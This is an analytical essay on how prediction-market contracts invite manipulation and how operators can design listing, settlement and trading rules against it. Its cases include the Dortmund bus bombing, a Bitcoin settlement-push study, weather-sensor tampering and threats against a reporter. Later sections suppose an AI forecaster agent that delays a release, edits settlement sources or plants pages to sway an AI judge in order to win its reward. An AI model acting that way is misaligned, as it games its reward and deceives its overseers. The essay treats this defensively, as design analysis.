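The point about small stakes is sound for the project he was defending. If each trader could spend at most $100 on 5-cent contracts that pay $1, a trader who caused an attack would make $1,900. That would hardly influence someone deciding whether to commit mass murder, although someone who had already decided could make a small profit. But small stakes also give informed people little reason to trade.

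Commercial exchanges allow much larger stakes. Macey and Enriques put trading on federally registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025. One Polymarket contract paid out if Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, was out of power by January 31, 2026. Some suspicious trades in that contract made a profit of about $485,346 on $38,533, at an average price of about 7.4 cents. Hanson's defence of a small pilot does not apply to a market where a single position can pay that much.

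His second reply was that anyone who plans a disaster can already bet on it in the stock market. The clearest example is from April 11, 2017, when three bombs exploded beside a bus carrying the players of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club, to a match. The explosions injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. Investigators found letters suggesting an Islamist motive, but federal prosecutors concluded that the bomber had planted them as a false trail and had used borrowed money to buy put options on the club's shares. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. In November 2018 a court in Dortmund convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

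The bombing supports Hanson's claim that ordinary markets can reward violence, and it shows that someone would attempt mass murder to win a financial bet. A put option was poorly suited to this, because the bomber needed the attack to succeed and also needed investors to sell the shares heavily, which they did not do. A contract on the attack itself would have paid out if the attack succeeded, however investors reacted. Event contracts can therefore increase the danger even where other bets exist.

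The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that every suspicious trade it examined had an innocent explanation, although people often cite the September 11 attacks as a second example. Shortly before the attacks, the volume of put options on the parent companies of United Airlines and American Airlines rose sharply. The Commission found that a single US institutional investor with no conceivable connection to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United puts on September 6, as part of a strategy that also included buying 115,000 shares of American. It traced much of the trading in American to an options newsletter that had recommended the trade to its subscribers on September 9.

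This finding slightly weakens both sides' cases. The attackers could have made a great deal of money in a deep market and apparently did not try, which suggests that terrorists with political aims respond weakly to financial rewards. But the attacks are also no evidence that terrorists already profit in this way. The man in Dortmund had no political aim, and a contract might create attackers like him.

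Hanson also argues that such a market could save lives by revealing a threat. If an attacker or an associate buys contracts, the price rises and the authorities can respond. The Diff adds that professional traders offer few contracts at any price when they suspect the buyer knows something they don't, so even a modest purchase should move the price a lot.

The Maduro trades suggest that a market's price may not give much warning. According to Macey and Enriques, they did not appear to have a significant effect on the price, even though the position paid out more than half a million dollars. A warning also helps only if someone notices it, believes it and knows what to do. The police could not tell from a price of 10% on "an attack this month" where the attack would happen or who would carry it out.

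Some information should stay secret, too. In February 2026 prosecutors in Tel Aviv indicted an Israeli reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets that allegedly drew on classified operational plans. In April federal prosecutors in New York charged a US Army master sergeant with using classified information about a covert operation to buy event contracts. Trades like these may make the price more accurate, but they could also warn the targets of an impending attack.

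Prosecutors accused the traders in both cases of misusing information, not of starting or changing an operation to win a bet. No case described here shows that an event contract caused a killing. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record is short, and an official who brought a strike forward by a day to meet a contract's deadline would be hard to detect because the official could cite many military reasons for the change.

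### Insurable interest

Insurers faced a similar problem in the eighteenth century, when people in England gambled by buying life insurance on strangers. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 made such policies void. Under the doctrine of insurable interest, the buyer must have a stake in the insured person's survival. For example, The Diff notes that a company can insure its own chief executive's life but not the life of a competitor's chief executive.

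The doctrine works by setting a loss against the payout. Suppose a policy pays *N*, the holder would lose *L* if the insured event happened, and causing the event would cost *C*. The holder's gain from causing it is

*N* − *L* − *C*.

The owner of a $300,000 house who insures it for $300,000 gains nothing by burning it down. If the owner could insure it for $600,000, arson would pay $300,000 before costs. Macey and Enriques give a policy for twice a house's value as an example of what the law does not allow. A stranger to the house has no *L*, and neither does the typical buyer of an event contract.

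In *Warnock v. Davis* (1881), the US Supreme Court was concerned that a life insurance policy bought as a wager gives its holder an interest in the insured person's early death. Requiring an insurable interest gives incomplete protection, because the buyer needs one only when the policy begins. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), a man who needed money for an operation had sold his policy to a doctor with no insurable interest in his life, and the Court upheld the sale.

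An exchange could not simply copy the rule. Event contracts change hands constantly, so checking only the first buyer would achieve little. Checking every buyer would limit the market to people hedging against a loss and exclude anyone who had merely made a better forecast. The rule's timing is still useful, because the law voids the dangerous policy at the outset and a court doesn't have to wait for a death and then determine why it happened.

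### The US listing rules

Exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", whatever their subject. As the CFTC explains in a June notice (Federal Register, 2026), a law passed in 2000 lets an exchange list a contract by certifying that it complies with the rules. The exchange, which will earn fees from the trading, is therefore usually the first to judge whether a contract meets the requirement.

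A decision described in the same notice shows how flexible the requirement is. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*, although a studio has considerable influence over that figure through its control of the marketing and release date. The CFTC was satisfied by the safeguards. An independent company would collect the figures. Anyone who held a large position and also controlled the film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Studios that traded had to set up internal firewalls, and their employees who compiled the revenue figures could not trade. Congress outlawed box-office futures a few weeks later, in the Dodd-Frank Act, so nobody learned how well these safeguards would have worked.

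That Act also lets the CFTC block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything unlawful under federal or state law, if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said that it would prevent markets in which people could "profit from devastating events". In 2011 the CFTC banned contracts in all five categories outright. According to the law firm Cahill, it did so without defining the categories or doing the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, and nearly every attempt to apply the ban has led to a dispute.

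The CFTC has since changed direction. It proposed a stricter categorical ban in May 2024, withdrew it in February 2026 and proposed a case-by-case review in June (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). It approved the final version on December 4. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*, so it cannot apply before February 2027.

The new rule does not automatically ban any category of contract. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC still expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. In each review, the CFTC will weigh the risks listed in the June proposal and the burden on the exchange's compliance systems against the contract's value for hedging and price discovery.

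FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* reports that, in the June proposal, the CFTC considered sports contracts on final scores and point differentials unlikely to cause a problem. It regarded contracts on injuries, officiating calls and single plays as likely to be contrary to the public interest. One player or referee can decide most of these outcomes alone.

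The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of a contract's listing, and the review normally lasts 90 days. If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the exchange. The CFTC will have to choose its cases carefully because exchanges list so many contracts. Macey and Enriques, citing CFTC figures, report more than 8,000 new listings in May 2026, compared with about 220 in all of 2021.

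The new rule also narrowly defines when a contract involves one of the five activities. Gayed explains that the contract's settlement must depend on whether the activity occurs, on its extent, or on some contingency within it. A contract on whether an official dies by assassination clearly qualifies, but one on whether a president leaves office by June may not, because it doesn't mention violence. An assassin could still make that contract pay out by killing the president.

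Polymarket's contract on an explosion during NASA's crewed Artemis II mission raised the same difficulty. The contract would pay if the vehicle exploded between the start of fuelling and an hour after landing. Polymarket said that it was not a bet on the astronauts' deaths. The Diff replied that it was plainly a way to bet on whether people would die, and that it created an obvious incentive to sabotage the launch. A listing rule based only on how a contract describes its event can fail to account for the easiest way to cause that event. The special rule may not cover contracts of this kind, in which case only the general requirement on manipulation would apply to them.

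### Excluding corruption-prone contracts

Macey and Enriques would rely mainly on that general requirement. They argue that a prediction market's main product is its price, which informed traders improve, so they would keep the existing rule that punishes insider trading only where it involves deception or a breach of duty. They cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that identified 967 likely insiders among about 1.72 million accounts. Those insiders accounted for about 0.2% of trading volume. Macey and Enriques conclude that insider trading is sporadic, and that employers and governments can punish their own people for it.

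They are much stricter about what they call corruption-prone event contracts, which are contracts on events that a participant can materially influence, directly or through people under the participant's influence. Intent is not part of the definition. A contract on the first pitch of a baseball game is corruption-prone even if nobody has tried to fix it, because the pitcher alone decides the result and a deliberately bad pitch looks like an accidental one. Their other examples include the words a chief executive uses on an earnings call, a celebrity's choice of outfit, a website outage, a flight delay and a blackout. On one earnings call, the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out the entire list of words that people had bet on.

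Exchanges and the CFTC would presume against listing such contracts, but an exchange could rebut the presumption with position limits, independent verification or a ban on trading by the people involved. It could also show that the contract was useful enough for hedging to justify the risk. This is why Macey and Enriques would allow contracts on interest rates, although only twelve people at the Federal Reserve vote on the rates. They also worry less about contests that a few people could rig but would probably get caught rigging, such as reality shows.

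Macey and Enriques favor acting at the listing stage mainly because deliberate manipulation is hard to prove afterward. After an outage, a prosecutor would have to prove that an engineer who held contracts caused it on purpose. Without the contract, the engineer could not profit from it by causing an outage, so there would be no such motive to prove. They contrast their approach with that of Turk and colleagues, who would keep the contracts and aggressively punish anyone who manipulated the outcome.

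Punishment after the event can work when the harm is small and the culprit is obvious, but no later penalty could make up for a death. In July 2026 the CFTC settled a case against George Santos, a former congressman who had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The contract was on Kalshi, a federally registered exchange. Santos had also tried to move the price in his favour by posting misleading messages about his plans. He gave up $17,569.98 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. Macey and Enriques see little harm in such a bet beyond the losses of people trading for fun and the damage to the exchange's reputation.

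The proposal is less convincing for markets inside organisations. Macey and Enriques say that excluding these contracts loses little forecasting value, which is true of contracts on a baseball pitch or a celebrity's outfit. Excluding contracts on a software release would lose more, because the staff who control the release are also its best-informed forecasters. A blanket exclusion would remove many of the questions most worth answering, so organisations will fairly often have to set the presumption aside and rely on safeguards instead.

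Their treatment of political contracts also needs to distinguish between replacing a system of government, which usually takes many people, and removing one leader, which may take only one person. Looking back at the Policy Analysis Market, they would forbid a contract on a biological attack but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. They note the irony that Kalshi's contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader proved extremely problematic to settle. A contract on a leader's departure has to specify what happens if the leader dies, and unless its terms prevent traders from profiting from the death, it is partly a bet on the leader being killed.

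### A listing test

An operator can combine these arguments by asking how few people could cause the event, how much money or effort they would need, how much harm the event would do, and how much they could win. The operator should answer these questions separately for each outcome, because people may be able to cause a delay easily but find it very hard to prevent one.

The operator should count the people in the smallest group that could produce the outcome by any route, including doing nothing. For a release delay, that group might be one engineer, or one AI agent with permission to merge code. The contract's wording is a poor guide to the group's size. Millions of voters choose the winner of an election, but a contract on a candidate's withdrawal depends on one person.

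The operator should use the lowest plausible cost for anyone in that group, since the person who can act at the lowest cost is the most likely to act. For an AI agent with the right tools, the operator should assume the cost is close to zero.

Harm means the damage to everyone outside the bet, and if it is grave, the operator should refuse to list the event without considering the stake. Suppose a forecast of whether a particular person will be killed is worth $1,000, and the operator values a life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use. The forecast is worth having only if the contract raises the chance of a killing by less than 1 in 10,000. For an attack that would kill 100 people, the limit is 1 in a million. No operator can estimate its own effect that precisely. Hanson's information argument could reverse the result if the price were more likely to prevent a killing than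 to cause one, but an operator would need evidence of that before listing the event, and the Maduro trades suggest the opposite.

For less serious harms, the operator can compare the stake with the cost. The stake is the most that everyone who might join the scheme could win together, including from related bets elsewhere, such as the put options in Dortmund. If that total is well below the cost, the contract is reasonably safe to list. If it isn't, the operator can lower the limits, change the contract or drop it.

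| Event | Fewest people who could cause it | Lowest plausible cost | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named official dies this year | One | A long prison sentence, which some people would risk | A death | Refuse at any stake |
| A president leaves office by June | One, through violence | The same | A death, possibly a war | Refuse unless the terms remove any gain from violence |
| A rocket with a crew explodes | One person with access | The same | Several deaths | Refuse at any stake |
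| The first pitch of a game is a ball | One | Almost nothing | Other bettors lose money | Refuse, since the forecast has little use |
| A company's release ships late | One person or agent with access to the code | $300 in the earlier example, or near zero for an agent | Customers wait | List if the total possible winnings stay below the cost |
| Unemployment rises this month | Many employers, or a few officials who handle the data | High | Poor policy decisions | List, and protect the data |
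| A hurricane reaches Florida by October | Nobody | Not applicable | None from the bet | List |

Changing the contract is often better than dropping it. Suppose the company expects to ship 20 releases this year. It could replace the contract on Friday's release with one that pays $1 multiplied by the share of the 20 that ship late. Delaying a release that would otherwise have shipped on time would then raise the payout by only 5 cents, so an agent with 1,000 contracts would gain $50 from sabotage that cost $300. If the contracts were on that release alone, the same delay would gain the agent $1,000. The company would still learn whether its schedules were realistic, though not whether to postpone Friday's launch event.

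This works only if the payout rises gradually with the number of late releases. If the contract instead paid $1 when more than ten releases were late, and ten already were, one more delay would again be worth the full dollar.

An operator can apply the same test to an AI forecaster's list of questions, treating the forecaster's reward as the stake. A question about whether a website will go down tomorrow passes if the agent can only search the web, but fails if the agent can send the site heavy traffic. The operator should therefore rerun the test whenever it gives an agent a new tool, even if the questions have not changed.

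## Writing settlement rules that are hard to push

An operator that lists an event must also set a settlement rule, which states how it will determine the outcome. How much a trader can gain from a small push depends on that rule. For example, holding back the release tag until ten past midnight would cost the agent far less than the $300 sabotage and pay just as well. The best measurements of this problem come from a contract on the price of Bitcoin.

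### Pushing a five-minute Bitcoin contract

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin costs at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as it did at the start. A new window begins every fiveminutes, so 288 contracts settle each day. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) argue in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that some traders profited by moving the price of Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds of a window.

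Suppose Bitcoin starts a window at $80,000, and "up" contracts pay out only if it closes at or above that price. Ten seconds before the close, it stands at $79,988. A trader holds 9,000 "up" contracts, bought at an average of 30 cents, which will pay nothing if the price doesn't move. The trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. This uses up the cheapest offers and lifts the price past $80,000 just as the window closes, so the contracts pay $9,000. The trader then sells the Bitcoin, and the price falls back.

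The contracts pay $6,300 more than they cost. If the trader loses $12 on each of the roughly 21 coins, the Bitcoin trades cost about $255, and fees of 0.1% on the purchase and the sale would add about $3,400. The trader still makes more than $2,600. The push is cheap because the trader gets nearly all of the $1.7 million back.

Polymarket takes its price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges by taking averages and medians, rather than from Binance alone. But other traders profit from any gap between exchanges, and their trades keep the prices within a few hundredths of a percent of one another. A push on the largest exchange can therefore move the combined price across the line.

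### The evidence for manipulation

Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading in the eight weeks after the launch with trading in mid-2025, before Polymarket offered any contracts of this kind. They measured net order flow, which is the value of Bitcoin that traders bought at the prices on offer minus the value they sold. In the final ten seconds of a window, net order flow rose by about 50% compared with the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract still traded near even odds, where a push was most likely to decide the result.

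Within ten seconds after the close, the price also reversed about a quarter of its final move in the near-even windows and a tenth in the others. If the late buyers had been acting on real news about Bitcoin, the price would have stayed where they moved it.

Dai and colleagues looked for the windows most likely to contain a push by dividing the net order flow in each window's final ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in that window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. Of these, 44% fell on weekends, compared with 27% of the other windows. Trading is thinner on weekends, so the same amount of money moves the price further.

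In 304 of the labelled windows, the market-implied probability of the favourite winning was at least 90% ten seconds before the close, and the late trading went against the favourite. The favourite lost in 34% of these windows, compared with 1% of ordinary windows with the same implied probability.

That comparison alone doesn't establish a motive, since a large purchase raises the price whatever the buyer's reason. The timing is stronger evidence of manipulation. The late trading began when the contract was introduced, was heaviest where it could change the payout, and moved the price only briefly.

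The main innocent explanation for the late Bitcoin buying is hedging. A market maker, who earns money by offering to buy and sell, may have sold many "up" contracts and will lose money if Bitcoin rises. Buying Bitcoin would offset that loss, and the purchase might accidentally push the price across the line. Dai and colleagues reply that the value of an almost decided contract barely responds to small changes in the Bitcoin price, so its seller has little to hedge. They also argue that market makers build their positions throughout the window and would hedge gradually, whereas the Bitcoin buying comes in one burst at the end.

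The pushes are too large to be plausibly explained by market makers hedging at the last moment. In windows with a large upward push, the market makers together had sold about 1,350 more "up" contracts than they had bought, so they could lose at most about $1,400. The net Bitcoin buying in the final ten seconds came to about $1.7 million, more than 1,000 times that amount.

### Who gained and who paid

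Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, the account from which a person trades. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the labelled windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. These wallets made $8.2 million in the labelled windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the labelled windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

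These wallets are only suspects, because the test selects them by profit, not by observed intent. The Binance records give the price, size and direction of each trade but not the trader's name, so nobody has matched a wallet to the person who bought the Bitcoin. The test will also pick up some lucky traders, who would break even in the other windows too.

A later result gives a rough idea of how much of these profits might come from luck and ordinary skill. Dai and colleagues ran the same profit test on the period after Polymarket changed its settlement rule, using the windows with the heaviest net trading over the final minute. The test picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits, although there was little other sign of manipulation. In an equally long period before the change, it picked out 921 wallets with $7.4 million. Trading volume was lower after the change, but not by enough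 to explain the difference. Luck probably accounts for some, but not most, of the original $8.2 million.

Manipulation can also hurt people who never trade with a manipulator. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin traders who see that someone has bought "up" contracts suspect that late buying of Bitcoin may be a push, so they raise Bitcoin's price less in response. A genuine late recovery is then less likely to lift Bitcoin's price back over the line. In their example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract whose chance of paying out has fallen to 47%. The same suspicion also limits the manipulator, because pushes move the price less if they become too common.

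### Lengthening the window

A push can change the result only if the price is already near the settlement threshold. A longer window allows more ordinary trading before the close, which usually moves the price further from the threshold. In the model, each round of trading is one Bitcoin order. If 30% of the orders come from people who know Bitcoin's true value, a push can decide the result 50% of the time after one round, 26% after five and 10% after fifteen.

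Polymarket also runs a fifteen-minute contract with the same settlement rule. In its final ten seconds, net order flow on Binance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal afterward. Small stakes can't explain these results, because the contract was the most heavily traded of its kind when Dai and colleagues measured it.

The longer window may not explain the whole difference either. If Bitcoin's price moves randomly, its typical distance from the line grows with the square root of time, so a fifteen-minute window should end very close to the line only about 40% less often than a five-minute one. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract launched, when traders may not yet have learned the trick. A longer horizon will probably help, but an operator can't count on a drop from 50% to 7%.

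This remedy delays the answer. Waiting another ten minutes matters little for a bet on Bitcoin, but a company deciding whether to postpone Friday's launch event can't replace its question with one about the end of the quarter.

### Settling on an average

Bloomberg reported the first version of the study on July 15, 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would stop settling on a single price. Since August 14, the five-minute contract has compared the average price over the 60 seconds before the close with the average over the 60 seconds before the start.

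A push that lasts ten seconds covers only a sixth of the final minute. If it raises the price by *x* dollars during those ten seconds, the average rises by

(50 × 0 + 10 × *x*)/60 = *x*/6.

Suppose the price stays $12 below the line for the whole minute. Under the old rule, the trader had to lift it by $12 at the close, but under the new one, the trader has to lift it by $72 for ten seconds. If the price moves in proportion to the amount bought, this takes six times as much Bitcoin at six times the markup, so the loss is about 36 times as high. Holding the price up by $12 for the full minute would be cheaper, but other traders would have 60 seconds to sell at the inflated price.

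Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days after it, leaving out a transition week when Polymarket used a 30-second average.

| | Single price, May 20 to August 6 | 60-second average, August 14 to October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in final-ten-second order flow since mid-2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Windows with a large late push | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| How often a favourite at 90% or more loses when a large push runs against it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
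| How often a favourite at 90% or more loses in other windows | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the 921 suspected wallets in windows with a large push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Their profit in all windows | $6.3 million | $0.4 million |

The fall from $7.4 million to $8,000 exaggerates the effect of the new rule. Wallets chosen for their past profits would tend to do worse later even if the rule had stayed the same, and only 323 of the 921 were still trading. The figures on how often favourites lost are better evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose those windows by the size of the late trading, not by who made money. After the switch, a large late push barely changed the favourite's chance of losing.

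Dai and colleagues looked for signs that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute, and found little. Favourites did lose more often in windows with heavy one-sided trading throughout the final minute, but real news could produce the same pattern. No more money changed hands in those windows than in others.

Established exchanges already use similar rules. CME Group, a large futures exchange, settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on its main stock index settle on the price from the closing auction, which pools many people's orders. An exchange could also settle on the price at a randomly chosen second of the final minute, so that a ten-second push would cover the chosen second one time in six. But someone has to run the random draw, and anyone who learned the result early could time a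 push to cover that second.

Settling on an average price makes a contract a little harder to understand. Bitcoin can finish below the line and "up" can still win, if the price was high enough earlier in the minute. For most traders, a rule that is harder to push is worth this small added difficulty.

A release date can't be averaged in this way, but the operator can remove the sharp cutoff that makes a small push so valuable. Suppose the company's contract pays 10 cents for each day the release is late, counted to the minute, up to $1. An agent that owns 1,000 contracts and holds back the tag until ten past midnight would now collect 69 cents instead of $1,000. The drawback is that the price no longer gives the probability of a delay. A price of 25 cents would mean that traders expect the release to be about two and a half days late.

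### Thermometers, reporters, maps and votes

To push the Bitcoin contract, a trader had to risk money in a large market. Other contracts settle on a single instrument or one person's account of events, which may be much cheaper to influence. *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), from the blog Techdirt, relates the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

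Polymarket's contracts on the daily temperature in Paris depended on a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Twice in April 2026, users won bets on unexpected temperature spikes there, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Météo-France, the national weather agency, examined the data, inspected the station and then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that betting on each contract was more than double the usual volume. One trader made thousands of dollars, and Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a hair dryer and a lighter as possible tools, but also the possibility of a lucky coincidence.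 The police were still investigating at the time of these reports, but if a hair dryer can change the reading, manipulating it costs almost nothing.

A bet's settlement can also come to depend on a reporter's account. On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile struck a wooded area outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and Emanuel Fabian reported the impact for The Times of Israel. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day excluded any missile that Israel intercepted, even if pieces of it landed and caused damage. Traders who had bet on "No" therefore needed the explosion to have come from the debris of an intercepted missile. Fabian writes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that more than $14 million was wagered on that date, while CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* gives $23 million.

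The first messages were polite requests for a correction. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request to change the report, and learned that the acquaintance had bet on the contract. The acquaintance offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. On March 15, a man calling himself Haim began sending threats that mentioned Fabian's family and a possible loss of $900,000. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threats, according to its story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian went to the police and didn't change the report. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

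The wording of the contract made Fabian a target. Nobody in these exchanges disputed that something had fallen near Beit Shemesh, but the payout depended on whether it was a warhead or debris, and few people could tell which. A contract on whether any part of an Iranian missile landed in Israel would have been easier to settle but less useful, since some debris falls on most days with an attack.

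Ferentinos, Borsky and Guillory (2026) write in *Why Prediction Markets Need Trust and Safety Professionals* that analysts have pointed to cases in which someone altered public data or reporting in a way that suited traders. A map of a war's front line would be an obvious target. If a contract on the capture of a town settles on one research group's map, a person with editing rights could mark the town as captured just before settlement and restore the map an hour later, too late to help the traders who had already lost.

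Traders can sometimes manipulate the final ruling even when the evidence is sound. Some blockchain markets settle disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency token, who get one vote per token. These voters may also hold the contracts in dispute. Suppose 4 million tokens normally take part, each worth $1, and a trader has $3 million riding on the ruling. Buying 4.1 million tokens would give the trader a majority. This costs more than the contracts are worth, but the trader can sell the tokens after the vote. If the tokens have lost 20% of their value by then, the trader loses only $820,000 on them.

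In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation. The allegation is not a court's finding, but any operator still has reason to compare the cost of controlling a vote with the largest sum that could depend on it.

### Using several sources

The obvious defence against someone warming a thermometer is to read three thermometers at different stations and take the middle value. One false reading then can't move the result far, so a manipulator has to tamper with two stations. Using several sources also reduces honest mistakes. If each of three sources is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time.

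Sources can be less independent than they seem. Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges, but a push on one can spread to the others. News reports have the same weakness. One of the people who wrote to Fabian complained that another news site was already quoting his report. An operator who counted both articles would have counted one reporter twice. It is better to trace each source to the person or instrument that made the original observation, and count those.

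The rule for combining sources also affects how easily a trader can manipulate a contract. If the contract pays "Yes" only when all three sources agree, a trader who holds "No" needs to corrupt just one. Under a majority rule, a trader on either side needs to corrupt two. The operator also has to specify what happens when a source is missing. If the contract falls back on whichever source is still working, a trader who controls one source can win by disabling the other two.

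Extra sources make a settlement rule somewhat less clear and slower to apply. Three stations may give three different temperatures on an ordinary day, and traders have to know in advance which number counts. The operator also has to wait for the slowest station.

### Appeals, refunds and deadlines

An appeal can correct a false reading if the manipulation leaves evidence. A temperature spike that no nearby station recorded is a good reason to review the reading. An appeal would do little for the Bitcoin contract, because the price did cross the threshold. The operator would have to prove why someone had traded, and the five-minute contract settles 288 times a day.

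Ferentinos and colleagues recommend independent dispute resolution and suggest starting from the adjudication services used in traditional betting. Adjudicators should hold no contracts on the outcome and should give written reasons. Appeals still delay payment and give traders more people to bribe or threaten. A small deposit, lost if the appeal fails, would discourage traders from appealing every bet they lose. If the deposit is too large, traders with little money can't challenge a bad ruling.

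Refunding traders when someone has tampered with a source can reward the tampering. Suppose a trader paid $900 for contracts that are now worth $20, and a thermometer reading will settle them. If a corrupted reading cancels the contracts and returns everyone's money, the trader can gain $880 by damaging the thermometer and making sure somebody notices. Settling on a backup source named in advance removes this incentive.

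Deadlines for evidence involve a similar choice. The worst threats against Fabian began five days after the missile fell, when traders still hoped that a changed article would change the ruling. If the contract had counted only what reports said 24 hours after the event, those threats could not have affected the payout. The first polite requests arrived within 24 hours, so this deadline would have shortened the campaign without preventing it. It would also have excluded honest corrections made later. An operator could accept late corrections, but only if they rest on new evidence from someone other than the original reporter.

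Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that platforms look for weak sources and likely targets, such as journalists and officials, before listing a contract. At that point, the platform can still easily change the wording or choose another source. Once people have money at stake, any change to the rules will favour one side.

### When an AI can reach the source

Settling the Bitcoin contract on a 60-second average protects it from traders who try to push the price, because each extra second of pushing costs them money. The average doesn't protect against an AI agent that can write to the price feed, since the agent could falsify all 60 seconds as easily as one. A longer window also makes pushing the price by trading harder, but it wouldn't stop anyone who can edit the final number.

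The operator of an AI forecaster should start by listing what the agent can write to. Suppose the company settles its release contract by a majority of three sources: the release tag, the download page and the deployment log. If the agent's account can edit all three, they are in effect one source under the agent's control. Adding a record kept by another team, under an account the agent can't use, would protect the contract better than adding two more pages on the same system.

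The agent may also influence whoever reads the source. The messages to Fabian began as plausible requests for a correction, and an agent with an email account could send similar ones to every reporter on a story with little effort. If another language model settles the questions by searching the web, the agent could publish pages written to change that model's answer. A fixed list of approved sources would exclude such pages, but it would also exclude genuine reports from sites not on the list.

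A separate system can copy the approved sources at set times into a log that the forecaster can't edit. Later changes to a website or a tag would then not affect the reward. The forecaster could still alter a source before it is copied, so the operator should also keep earlier versions and check any change made shortly before settlement. Someone needs the authority to overrule the log when it contains an honest error, and the forecaster should have no way to contact that person about the case.

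## Deciding who may trade, how much, and how to catch abuse

A market can settle a bet correctly and still pay the person who caused the outcome. If a baseball pitcher deliberately throws a pitch into the dirt, the umpire correctly calls it a ball, and everyone who bet on a ball wins, including the pitcher if he bet. Better thermometers and longer averaging periods don't prevent this. The market's operator has to decide who may trade, limit how much they may hold, and look for people who break the rules.

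### People who controlled the event

On December 7, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a leading relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, of conspiring with gamblers to rig pitches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025), the scheme began around May 2023. Clase agreed in advance on the speed or type of a pitch, often the first one to a new batter, and threw many of these pitches into the dirt so the umpire would call them balls. The gamblers won at least $400,000. Prosecutors said Clase's teammate Luis Ortiz joined in June 2025, and the gamblers promised each man $5,000 for one of Ortiz's pitches and $7,000 for another in a later game. Before the later game, Clase allegedly gave an accomplice $15,000 to bet on Ortiz's pitch.

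The betting exposed the scheme after about two years. Fortune (2025) reported that both pitchers had been on leave since July 2025 while Major League Baseball investigated unusually high betting during games they pitched. Neumeister (2026), in *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*, reports that the jury convicted Ortiz of conspiring to launder money but acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges.

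The stakes were far smaller when three candidates for Congress used Kalshi to trade on their own campaigns. *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 congressional candidates* (Bedayn and Riddle, 2026) reports that Matt Klein of Minnesota bet $50 that he would win his primary, Mark Moran of Virginia said he had traded $100 on himself, and Ezekiel Enriquez of Texas bet less than $100. Kalshi's own compliance staff pursued all three and suspended them for five years in April 2026. According to the law firm Lowenstein, Klein and Enriquez cooperated and agreed to pay $539.85 and $784 respectively, while Moran refused to settle and received a penalty of $6,229.30.

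A candidate's $50 bet on winning would hardly change how they behave, since candidates already want to win. A bet on losing would be more worrying, and so would a bet on whether they will run, which they alone decide. One of the two markets Moran traded in was on who would run for public office that year.

George Santos, the former congressman who traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, made most of his money before the contract settled. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) reports that he began buying "Yes" contracts on February 12. On February 22 he asked his followers whether he should wear a muted or a bedazzled suit, the price rose sharply, and he sold everything. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "No". On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching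 from an airport television, the price of "No" jumped, and he sold again.

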